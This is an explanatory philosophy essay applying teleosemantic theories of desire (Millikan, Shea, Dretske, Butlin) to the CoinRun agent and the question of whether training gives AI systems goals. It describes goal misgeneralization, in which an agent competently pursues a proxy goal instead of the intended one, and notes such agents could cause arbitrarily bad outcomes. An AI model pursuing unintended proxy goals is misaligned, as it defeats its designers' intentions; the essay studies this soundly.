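# Teleosemantic accounts of desire and the goals that AI systems learn in training

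## What is a learned goal, and how can it differ from the intended one?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what a belief or desire is about by the effects for which natural selection, learning or a similar process kept states of that kind. Philosophers developed these theories for animals and people, but they also bear on a practical question in artificial intelligence. Engineers produce many AI agents by trial, reward and adjustment, and the finished agent sometimes pursues an outcome that nobody intended. To say that such an agent has the wrong goal, we need an account of what makes an outcome its goal.

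A standard small example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a version in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random accessible places, the agent still got past the obstacles and enemies to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. The same thing happened in several training runs with different random seeds.

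One could say that this agent wanted the coin. The designers rewarded nothing else, and an agent that wanted coins but believed they were at the right-hand end would behave the same way. Langosco and colleagues themselves allow that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might fail to recognize it elsewhere. The measurements are not quite decisive. Their agent missed the displaced coin less often than an agent unable to see coins at all would have, but in a replication by Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), making the coin invisible barely changed the reward.

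We can best predict where the agent goes by assuming that its goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues give roughly this interpretation, saying that the agent learned to "move right" rather than to "move to the coin". But this description fits more than one possible goal, since an agent that ran towards a tall, left-facing wall would behave in much the same way on an ordinary level.

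The remaining answer is that the agent wants nothing. The agent is a neural network that chooses each move from a single picture of the screen, with no memory of earlier pictures. Perhaps a picture with a gap in it makes jumping likely, most other pictures make running right likely, and no part of the network stands for any outcome. Getting past obstacles is not enough to show wanting, since a river gets round many of them without wanting to reach the sea. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but a sign of wanting is not the same as wanting. A person can also want something without trying to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but makes no attempt to get one because she is unwilling to go shopping. Whether the CoinRun agent's running counts as trying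 is also part of the dispute.

### How training shapes the agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. In CoinRun, the policy is carried out by a neural network that takes in the pixels of the screen and assigns a probability to each possible move. The network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which probabilities it assigns for each picture. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the agent's moves.

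Reward is a number that the designers' program assigns while the agent plays. In CoinRun, touching the coin yielded 10 and ended the episode, and everything else yielded 0. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization. It collects a stretch of play and compares the reward that followed each move with the reward expected from that position, which a second component, the critic, estimates. The algorithm then performs a gradient update, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that makes moves that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, with updates throughout.

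The reward goes to the training algorithm, which uses it to change the policy's weights. The policy's only input is the screen, so it doesn't receive the reward the way a dog receives a biscuit. Reward can also shape the policy only through situations that arise in training. The rule "10 for touching the coin" applies to a coin in the middle of a level, but no such coin appeared in training, so that part of the rule never changed the weights.

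When training ends, the designers typically freeze the agent's weights and put it to use, which is called deployment. If the situations it meets in deployment differ systematically from those in training, researchers call this distributional shift. Moving the coin was a very simple distributional shift.

### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call what happened in CoinRun goal misgeneralization. They call R, the reward function that the agent trained on, the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, after a distributional shift, the agent earns little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function, R′, which they call its behavioral objective. A more common name for such a substitute is a proxy goal, meaning an outcome that occurred together with the intended one in training but can occur without it later.

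The phrase "acting capably" has to exclude an agent that merely does badly, and for this they offer a formal test. Take a trajectory τ, the record of states and actions in an episode. Ask how probable τ would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, and how probable if it came from a "device", meaning a fixed rule for acting that optimizes nothing:

P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over candidate reward functions R

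P_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over candidate devices d

P(R) and P(d) are prior probabilities, the weight one gives each candidate before looking at the behaviour. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and P_agent(τ) is on average greater than P_device(τ). If the reward is low and P_device(τ) is greater on average, the agent has lost its capabilities. A CoinRun agent that fell into pits or got stuck against the first obstacle would be an example.

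Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that headed efficiently for the goal's former location, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized route, it gave a probability of about 0.07. The researchers constructed all of these paths by rule instead of taking them from a trained network. The formula therefore sorts clear cases correctly, but it is not yet a usable test. They acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over objectives is hard to find.

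*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, defines the phenomenon a little differently. It requires that the system's behaviour in the new situation fit some goal other than the intended one, and that the system be capable of achieving the intended one. An agent that ran to the wall because it had become unable to reach coins would not count. The CoinRun agent presumably does count, because a network that can cross the whole level could stop halfway. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a summary on DeepMind's website by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), says more simply that the system's capabilities generalize but its goal does not.

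The word "correct" in that title separates goal misgeneralization from an older worry, that the reward itself is wrongly specified. Suppose the CoinRun designers had wanted the agent to get the coin but had written a program that rewarded it for touching the right-hand wall. An agent that ran past the coin to the wall would then have received full reward, and the mistake would have been the designers'. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by whether the unintended behaviour scores well on the reward function. It does when the reward is misspecified, but in goal misgeneralization it would score badly if the reward function were applied. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can also occur together, since designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize even that goal in an undesirable way.

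Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new environments, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but diverge from it afterwards. Neither condition is rare, but together they are not sufficient, since the agent might still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier to learn with the given network and algorithm. The researchers expect the agent to favor a proxy that rests on simpler features or comes up more often than the reward. They also argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong objective can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

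Both definitions leave "goal" informal. Langosco and colleagues speak of what an agent "appears" to optimize and explain that by "goal" they mean goal-directed behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues require only that the behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that there be a goal or "desire" inside the system. Their approach is in the spirit of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires where this helps to predict it. Shah, Varma and colleagues also allow that several goals may fit the same behaviour, and they define "capability" only provisionally.

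For an engineer who wants to flag a failure this may be enough. It does not settle what the agent wanted, and the formalism itself makes the gap visible. Langosco and colleagues infer a behavioral objective by Bayes' rule, on which the probability of R given τ is proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R). Apply this to the training levels. There the same paths lead to the coin and to the right-hand end, so τ is about equally probable on either hypothesis, the likelihoods cancel, and what remains is

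P(coin | τ) / P(right end | τ) = P(coin) / P(right end)

Observing more training levels does not change the prior odds on whether the agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand end. Levels with a displaced coin shift the odds heavily towards the right-hand end, but this assumes that an agent pursuing the coin would know where it is. The hypothetical agents in the grid experiment could observe the position of their goal, so the candidates did not include the agent that someone who answers "the coin" has in mind, one with the intended goal but a false belief about its location.

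### Content and direction of fit

In philosophy, the content of a mental state is what the state is about. The content of Galileo's belief that the earth moves is that the earth moves. A belief's content determines what would make it true, and a desire's content determines what would fulfil it, which is called the desire's satisfaction condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* likens beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. The comparison with commands is useful here because a command such as "Shut the door" has a satisfaction condition, that the door be shut, even if nobody obeys it.

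Beliefs and desires also differ in what has to change when they do not match the world. Anscombe imagined a man who goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the end the two lists may be identical. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book of that name, explains that when a list does not match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, while the detective changes his list. The detective's list resembles a belief, which has to fit the world, and the shopper's resembles a desire, which the world has to fit. The usual name for this difference is direction of fit.

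Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, report the popular formula that beliefs aim to track the world and desires aim to impose themselves on it. They argue against using this difference in direction of fit to say what beliefs and desires are. Even if they are right, a desire still has a satisfaction condition, which is a state of affairs that would fulfil it.

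In these terms, the three answers about the CoinRun agent disagree over a satisfaction condition. Suppose the coin has been moved, and the agent jumps over the last obstacle and reaches the wall at the right-hand end without touching the coin. Its movements are the same whichever answer is right. If its goal was to touch the coin, the goal was not satisfied and the agent made some kind of mistake. If its goal was to reach the right-hand end, the goal was satisfied, although this was not what the designers intended. If it had no goal, there was nothing to satisfy.

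An account of the content of desires has to allow for desires that go unfulfilled, even those that nearly always do. An agent's goal therefore can't simply be whatever its behaviour tends to bring about. If it were, an agent that regularly failed would by definition want to fail, and a moth that circles a lamp until it dies would want to die. Teleosemantic theories use the biological notion of a function to allow for unfulfilled desires.

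### Functions, including the ones that go unperformed

Every healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the view that most defenders of teleosemantics favour, this is because pumping blood helped animals with earlier hearts survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist today, while the noise didn't help. An item's selected-effects function is the effect of past items of its type that explains why items of that type persist.

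The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces the idea to the philosopher Larry Wright, who proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The first condition makes it hard to see how a defective item could have a function, since the item must actually produce Z. The second condition is too broad. When a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip persists because it conducts the current through him, but conducting current is not the grip's function. Later versions, including those of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, drop the first condition and replace the second by defining an item's function as what items of its type were selected for.

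Defining function by history explains how something can malfunction. A heart with a ruined valve may be unable to pump, but it belongs to a line of hearts that exist because their predecessors pumped, so pumping is still its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. This standard is descriptive. To say that a heart is malfunctioning is to compare it with the history of its kind, and that alone does not imply that anyone ought to do anything about it.

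A trait can also lose its function. The emu's ancestors flew, but the emu's vestigial wings no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers count only recent selection when assigning functions. Processes other than natural selection can also give things functions. David Papineau has appealed to learning, and Fred Dretske to conditioning, in which an animal's experience of reward causes an inner state to start controlling a movement. For a theory of content, the process must not depend on anyone's thoughts or intentions, because the theory would then presuppose what it sets out to explain.

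According to teleosemantic accounts, a desire is for the outcome that explains why selection favoured the desire or the mechanism that forms it. A desire that fails to bring about that outcome is still for it, just as a failing heart is still for pumping blood.

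## How does Millikan's theory fix what a desire is for?

Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics is probably the most widespread. She starts with a notion of function that covers hearts, habits, words and states of mind, and then explains which functions give a representation its content. On this view, desires are representations because each stands for some outcome.

### Proper functions and Normal conditions

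Millikan calls a selected-effects function a proper function. Millikan (1989) defines the term in two clauses. The first covers items, such as hearts, that are reproductions of earlier items and exist because the earlier ones performed the function. The second covers items made by a device that has a function F and normally performs it by making items of that kind. These items get F from the device as a derived proper function. Many desires can only have derived functions, because nobody has had those desires before.

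Reproduction need not involve genes. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, applies the idea to language. Speakers go on using imperative sentences because hearers comply often enough, and hearers go on complying because doing so benefits them often enough. An imperative sentence therefore has the proper function of getting the hearer to do what it describes.

Most things can perform their functions only in the right circumstances. The philosopher Marc Artiga describes Millikan's account of these circumstances in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. A Normal explanation, with a capital N, explains how items of a type performed their function on the past occasions when they did so. For the heart, it includes an oxygen supply, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses. Normal conditions are the circumstances that such an explanation has to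 include. A complete explanation would have to include even the fact that gravity stayed constant, so the theory uses the least detailed explanation.

Normal conditions don't have to be common. A sperm cell needs an ovum to perform its function, but very few ever meet one. Millikan gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. A mechanism can spread because of rare successes if those successes matter enough.

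### What the consumer needs and what it brings about

Millikan places every representation between two mechanisms, a producer that makes it and a consumer that uses it. The producer's function is to help the consumer by making the representation in suitable circumstances, and the consumer's function is to do something useful in response. The two may belong to the same animal or to different ones. When a monkey gives an alarm call, the producer is in the caller and the consumers are in the monkeys that hear it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, describes how monkeys run up trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses determine what the calls represent. Running up a tree is a good way to survive a leopard, so the first call represents a leopard.

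The content of a descriptive representation is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the Normal way. In Millikan's example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet may help someone keep off the rain or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. These uses are very different, but the belief can properly serve either one only if the umbrella is in the closet.

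A directive representation has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about a certain state of affairs, and that state of affairs is its satisfaction condition. Millikan compares this kind of representation to a blueprint. Her 1995 essay, though, takes the notion of a satisfaction condition for granted and explains only what makes a representation directive. Artiga turns the idea into an explicit rule that if a representation has the function of making its consumer produce an effect E, then it directively represents E.

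When someone wants a drink of water, the consumer of the desire is the machinery that uses it to choose and control actions. When the desire guides this machinery properly, the person ends up drinking, so the desire is for a drink. The producer is the machinery that forms desires, and its job is to form ones that would benefit the person if fulfilled. If someone comes to want a drink from a poisoned well, the producer has failed at its job, but the desire is still for a drink from that well.

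Philosophers call theories of this kind consumer-based because they explain a representation's content largely in terms of its user. Informational theories instead explain content in terms of what the representation's producer has the function of responding to.

### New desires and unsatisfied ones

A theory that ties the content of desires to their history has difficulty with new kinds of desire. Perhaps nobody has ever wanted to climb Mount Everest backwards. If somebody now wants to, the effects of earlier desires of that kind can't explain why this one exists, because there were none.

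Millikan uses derived functions to explain what a desire is for, and she introduces them with the example of a chameleon. A mechanism in the chameleon's skin rearranges pigment to match the background, and chameleons have this mechanism because matching the background hid their ancestors from predators. A chameleon on a background that no chameleon has ever sat on may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The new pattern still has the function of hiding this chameleon on this background, because the mechanism that produced it hides chameleons by matching their skin to the background.

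The machinery that forms and uses desires has a long history too, even when a particular desire has none. It forms desires in response to a person's situation, and in favourable circumstances those desires move the person to fulfil them. The desire to climb Everest backwards is one stage in such a process, and its function is to help produce the later stages, which end in a backward climb if everything goes properly. This requires a systematic relation between desires and the outcomes they are for, like the one between the chameleon's patterns and its backgrounds. Millikan defends an account of that relation in other works.

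The same reasoning explains why a desire can go unsatisfied without losing its content. Millikan is willing to suppose that the overwhelming majority of our desires never come true. Some, such as the desire that it rain tomorrow, depend on things our actions can't affect, and others, such as the desire to square the circle, can never be satisfied. She still holds that desires have the function of getting themselves fulfilled, because that function depends on how the whole system worked on the occasions that account for its survival. On those occasions, it formed useful desires and led to their fulfilment.

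The desire to square the circle is still an awkward case. No such desire has ever led to a squared circle, whereas a failing heart descends from hearts that pumped. The desire's function must come entirely from the general machinery of desire, so the theory depends heavily on that machinery having a definite rule for matching desires to outcomes.

### Representations that face both ways

On Millikan's view, separate beliefs and desires are a late and sophisticated development. Many simpler representations are both descriptive and directive at once. She calls these pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

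One of her examples is the call that a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. If natural selection has favoured this call only because it brings the chicks to the food, so that they eat, then the call is directive, with a content something like "come here now and eat". But coming to the hen nourishes the chicks only if there is food where she is, so the call is also descriptive, with a content something like "here's food now". The call presumably sets a chick moving directly, without the chick forming a belief that there is food over there, consulting a desire to eat, and concluding that it should go.

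The honeybee's dance works in the same way but carries more detail. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a pattern that varies with the nectar's distance and its direction relative to the sun. The other bees fly accordingly. A given dance might mean both that there is nectar 800 metres away towards the sun and that the bees are to fly there and gather it. If the dance changes, both contents change. Millikan mentions evidence that the dance first leads a bee to mark the nectar on an inner map of its surroundings. The dance could still both describe and direct, because the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee only ever uses it to fly to the place and collect nectar.

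Millikan thinks the hen's call is more basic than a belief-like signal joined to a desire-like one. An animal can use a purely descriptive representation only by combining it with a representation of a goal, and vice versa. This requires practical inference, which is working out what to do from what it wants and how things are. The animal must also be able to store information for which it has no immediate use, or represent a goal that it does not yet know how to reach. A chick can respond to the hen without any of these abilities. Millikan adds that evolution often turns one general-purpose structure into several specialized ones, so we should expect beliefs and desires to have come later than pushmi-pullyu states.

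Millikan thinks humans have these states too. She suggests that an intention directs what a person does and also describes what they are going to do, so that they can plan around it. The two contents are the same here, unlike in the hen's call. Perception may be another example, since seeing a gap in a fence as something one could climb through represents both how the fence is and a way of moving. The psychologist James Gibson called such opportunities for action "affordances".

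### Is every representation pushmi-pullyu?

Artiga argues that Millikan's theory, together with her account of pushmi-pullyu states, has the consequence that all representations must be pushmi-pullyu, which Millikan does not want. By the theory's definition, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer that have certain functions. The consumer has the function of producing some effect E, and the Normal explanation of how it does so mentions some condition S, so by the rule for descriptive content the representation describes S as holding. The representation is also supposed to make the consumer produce E, so by the rule for directive content it directs the consumer to produce E. This reasoning does not depend on the kind of representation, so it applies to all of them.

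If that is right, there are no pure beliefs or pure desires. Artiga thinks this also removes the main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu states. Purely descriptive and purely directive states were supposed to have developed from them, but if the argument works, no state can have one kind of content without the other.

The natural reply is that a belief, unlike a hen's call, does not prompt any particular action. Someone who believes there is an umbrella in the closet may fetch it, lend it or leave it there. Papineau and Millikan have both held that a representation no longer tied to particular behaviour has no directive content. Artiga answers with an imaginary variation on a real alarm signal. Beavers slap the water with their tails when danger approaches, and other beavers escape. In Artiga's variation, some beavers hide on hearing the slap, some run, some attack, some guard the burrow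 and some stop to think. The slap would still mean that a predator was near, but only because all these responses were useful when one was. To identify what the slap means, we therefore have to pick out a set of responses it was supposed to produce, and if there is such a set, Artiga says, the signal directs its hearers to produce one of them.

This would give beliefs an odd sort of directive content, an instruction to do one of a great many things. It would also give desires descriptive content, which is even odder. An animal can drink only where there is water, so the Normal explanation of how the desire to drink is fulfilled has to include the presence of water. By Artiga's reasoning, the desire would then describe water as available, and anyone who wanted to drink in a desert without water would be misrepresenting the desert.

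Millikan has rejected Artiga's argument as resting on misunderstandings of her position. One could also accept that there is a conflict and blame her theory of content for it. The case for pushmi-pullyu states is that simple organisms fit their behaviour to changing circumstances without inference, which doesn't depend on any particular account of how content arises. The case is weaker for creatures like us, because if a person can detach the descriptive half of an intention and reason from it separately, the intention begins to look like two joined representations. But giving up Millikan's theory of content would also mean giving up her rule for what a desire is for, and Artiga's argument does not require that. Even if every desire also carried some descriptive content, its directive content would still be what its consumer has the function of bringing about.

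### Shea's test

Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, keeps much of Millikan's approach but does without separate producers and consumers. He starts from what he calls task functions. These are, roughly, outcomes that a system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own persistence has stabilized. An inner state R gets its content from its part in explaining how the system achieves such outcomes. Provided that R correlates with a condition C, Shea distinguishes the two kinds of content as follows:

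- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C is part of the explanation.
- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining when R occurs is part of the explanation, and this part does not go via R's producing C.

In both cases C has to contribute to the explanation directly, not merely by correlating with something else that does. A rough way to apply the test is to ask whether R would still be useful if C already held. A directive R would not be, since its role is to bring C about, whereas a descriptive R is useful because C holds or soon will.

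The last part of the descriptive rule keeps successful commands from automatically counting as descriptions of their own success. A state that leads an animal to get sugar makes it more likely that the animal will have sugar, but this alone does not make the state a report that it has some. A state can still have both directive and descriptive content. For example, the motor command to raise the right arm directs the arm to go up. Other parts of the nervous system also use the command to tense muscles in the legs and pelvis before any sensation comes back from the arm. These adjustments help because the arm is about to go up, and they would help just as much if the nervous system had learned of the movement in some other way. The command therefore also has the descriptive content that the arm is about to go up.

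Shea agrees with Millikan about the bee dance, but he denies that his own account leads to Artiga's conclusion. "Do one of these hundred things" is a poor candidate for explaining how a system succeeds, because no plausible process inside the system would depend on so vague a fact at any stage. He thinks Millikan can reply similarly, since in her theory directive content comes from the most immediate Normal explanation of the consumer's behaviour. The requirement that R correlate with C also seems to deal with the thirsty traveller. Thirst is no more likely to occur where there is water, so it does not describe water as present. But it does tend to occur when the body is short of water, so simple thirst may be a pushmi-pullyu state after all.

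Shea also reports that Millikan's later work sets a stricter criterion for purely directive representations, which requires a system that can detect when the represented outcome has come about, so that the behaviour then stops. Shea regards this as an additional sophistication, and his own test does not require it even of pure directives. He designed the test for states simpler than human beliefs and desires, so a state can pass as directive without being a desire in the everyday sense.

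### What drives the CoinRun agent?

None of these works discusses CoinRun, and applying their theories to it takes some assumptions. The main one is that training can give parts of a network proper functions. Millikan says in *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014) that behaviour learned by trial and error can have proper functions, because the learner copies it from earlier behaviour. If something similar is true of the CoinRun agent, we can treat the earlier layers of its network as a producer and the later layers, which determine the next move, as a consumer.

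Suppose a pattern of activity in the middle of the network occurs when an obstacle is just ahead and makes a jump likely. In training, jumping at such moments helped the agent towards its reward because there was an obstacle to clear. By Millikan's rules, the pattern both represents that an obstacle is ahead and directs a jump. Shea's test gives the same result, since the pattern is useful both because the obstacle is there and because it produces the jump. The pattern is a pushmi-pullyu representation, much like the hen's call, and it works without a separate state representing a wish to get past obstacles.

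It is less clear what drives the agent to the right. It could be a purely directive state with the content "get the coin", which combines with descriptive states about the layout of the level. Little in the training favoured such a state. The task was the same in every episode, so the agent never had to switch goals. An agent that had to fetch a coin in some episodes and a key in others, depending on a signal, would need an internal state that varied with the target and could combine with information about where things were. The CoinRun agent also never had to notice that it had succeeded, because touching the coin ended the episode. Its training therefore gives no evidence that it could meet Millikan's stricter criterion.

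The agent's behaviour could still have a purpose. According to *Naturalizing Intentionality*, a natural purpose involves intentionality, the property of being about something, only when something explicitly represents that purpose. The purpose of the eyeblink reflex is to protect the eye, but presumably nothing in the reflex represents a protected eye. Similarly, running right may have had the function of getting the coin, although no state of the network was a desire for the coin.

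The architecture alone is not enough to determine whether the agent compares a represented target with a represented position. Even an agent with no memory passes each picture through many layers, and some of them might make this comparison. Finding out would require looking inside the network. But pushmi-pullyu states would be enough to produce the behaviour that Langosco and colleagues observed, and this is the simpler hypothesis.

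If that hypothesis is right, it undermines the suggestion that the agent wanted the coin but had a false belief about where it was, because that kind of mistake requires a belief and a desire that can vary independently. A pushmi-pullyu state can still be false. Suppose that running right did have the function of getting the coin. Then one of the Normal conditions for running right was that the coin lay in that direction, and the state that drives the running represents the coin as lying there. Once the agent has run past a displaced coin, that state is false. The agent is like a bee that follows a dance to a meadow that has since been mown. It is wrong about where the coin is, but it has no separate desire for the coin that could have sent it back.

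## Does training give an AI system goals of its own?

The discussion of the CoinRun agent relied on the assumption that training can give functions to parts of a network. That assumption needs a defence. Even if it is right, something can have a function without having goals. The heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood but has no goals.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Engineers measure how badly a network is doing by a number called the loss. In reinforcement learning they define it so that, roughly, a lower loss goes with more reward. A gradient update changes each weight w by

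Δw = −η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w increased. Suppose that some group of connections helps the network to recognize obstacles. Weakening the group would raise the loss, so the updates preserve or strengthen it. Part of the reason why the finished network contains these connections is then that they helped to recognize obstacles, which is the kind of history that selected-effects functions require. A connection that never made any difference to the loss may survive training too, but it has no function.

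Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection. They think the crucial difference from natural selection is that mutations are random, whereas gradient updates change the weights in the direction of lower loss. In their view, this difference does not matter to teleosemantics, because both processes provide a standard for telling normal performance from abnormal. This seems right, because a selected-effects function does not depend on whether the first item of its type arose by luck. If some chemical had made useful mutations more common than harmful ones, hearts would still exist because they pumped blood.

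Another difference is harder to dismiss. Natural selection works on a population of varying members, some of which leave more descendants than others, while gradient training usually adjusts a single network, with no rival networks that die out. On many versions of the selected-effects theory, including Millikan's, only copies of earlier things have functions. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, drops this requirement. On his theory, an item's function is the effect that helped it to be reproduced or retained in a population when others were not. Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them functions.

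Garson's definition refers to a population in order to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but withstanding erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson also distinguishes neural selection, in which some connections in the brain outlast others, from neural construction, in which the brain's activity leads it to build new connections. His theory gives new functions to the products of selection. A gradient update, which alters all the weights a little at once, looks more like construction.

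For reinforcement learning, there is a good answer to this. The variants that compete are the different moves the agent tries in similar situations. This is very close to operant conditioning, the learning of behaviour through reward, which Garson and Millikan both accept as a source of functions. In a later article, Garson gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry is the best way to attract its father's attention.

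The answer works less well when the training program supplies the correct output for every input, because the network doesn't have to try alternatives. One could reply that the alternatives exist in the calculation used to adjust the network. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes this adjustment as a matter of making small changes to the weights and checking whether they would have made the error larger or smaller. But it is doubtful whether networks that exist only in a calculation can form a population in Garson's sense.

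Shea avoids the problem by counting learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right, alongside natural selection. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows him. This risks giving functions to too many things, as Wright's definition did with the grip on the electric pole. Butlin argues that learning is different because it can build complex adaptations step by step and enables systems to bring about outcomes robustly. Learning mechanisms also have functions themselves, which come from natural selection or from designers.

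So the absence of competing networks matters to some versions of the theory, but reinforcement learning can still give functions to what it preserves, even though people set up the training. According to Garson, something can acquire a function through a process that involves minds, such as the selection of artifacts, without that function consisting in anyone's thoughts about it. The designers of CoinRun chose what to reward, but which habits survived depended on what earned the reward.

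### Dretske's theory of agency

Butlin's main question is what a system needs, beyond parts with functions, in order to be an agent and have goals. He starts from a theory by Fred Dretske, on which an action is behaviour governed by thought. An output of type B is an action, on this theory, if an internal state of type R causes it and three conditions hold:

- States of type R correlate with some feature E of the environment.
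- The system has learned to produce B when it is in a state of type R.
- It learned this partly because R correlates with E.

Suppose that a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system goes into a certain state when there are red pellets in front of it. The bird pecks at some of them while exploring, finds them palatable, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The connection between the state and the pecking formed because the state went with red pellets. For Dretske, the state thereby comes to represent red pellets, and the pecking is an action. (His theory of what the bird desires is a separate one.)

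The requirement of learning excludes thermostats. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating, but its manufacturer put the connection there. The requirement also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection must come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin thinks part of the answer may be that an agent must have some independence from the information its designers put into it, but he largely accepts Dretske's requirement in order to raise a different problem.

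AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, is a problem for Dretske's theory. It learned by supervised learning, in which the training program gives the network a photograph, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts its weights to make the correct label more probable next time. After enough training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and makes it answer "panda". Training made the pattern produce this answer because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has the function of classifying pictures much as the heart has the function of pumping blood. Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak.

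### How credit passes backwards

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN receives the screen's pixels as input and the game score as reward, but nobody tells it which move would have been correct. Its moves also affect what it sees next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. To do well, DQN has to learn which moves lead to situations where it can score later, even if those moves score no points at the time.

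It does this by estimating a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms together are a revised estimate of the move's value, and the error is the difference between that and the old estimate.

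A small invented game illustrates the effect. The agent starts at a fork. Going left earns 1 point and ends the game. Going right earns nothing but leads to a chest, and opening the chest earns 10 points and ends the game. Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards its revised value. The agent sometimes tries moves at random, and this time it goes right and opens the chest. Going right earned nothing and led to a situation with an estimated value of 0, so the estimate for going right stays at 0. Opening the chest produces an error of 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5.

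The second time, the agent arrives at a chest that it already values at 5. The error for going right is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its value rises to 2.25. Repeating the same route gives these estimates:

| | Going right at the fork | Opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| After the first game | 0 | 5 |
| After the second game | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After the third game | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the long run | 9 | 10 |

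The value of going left never rises above 1, so by the end of the second game the agent prefers to go right, although going right has never itself earned a point. It goes right because of what this makes possible later. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental.

AlexNet could not have learned anything similar. Its training compared the answer for each photograph only with that photograph's label, so even if an answer had affected which photographs came next, training could not have reinforced it for its effect on later answers.

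### Functions of parts, goals of wholes

On Butlin's instrumental view, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and functions to promote a specific form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

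The second condition does not require the system to have a model of its environment. In Monte Carlo control, the agent plays many complete episodes, records how much reward followed each action in each situation, and then favours the actions with the highest average reward. It never represents which situation an action leads to. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because the situations its actions lead to affect those averages. He excludes a program that calculates the best route from a map its programmer supplied, because it learns nothing. He also excludes a program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever does not change the situation in which it pulls the next.

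The CoinRun agent meets Butlin's condition, although it learned by a different algorithm from DQN's. Its jumps over obstacles earned no immediate reward, and training made them more probable because reward followed later. If Butlin is right, the agent had a goal even if every representation in its network was of the pushmi-pullyu kind. He distinguishes having a goal in this sense from having a goal in mind, as a person may when acting, and from the behaviour that psychologists call goal-directed as opposed to habitual. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he reserves a more demanding form of agency, acting for reasons, for systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead.

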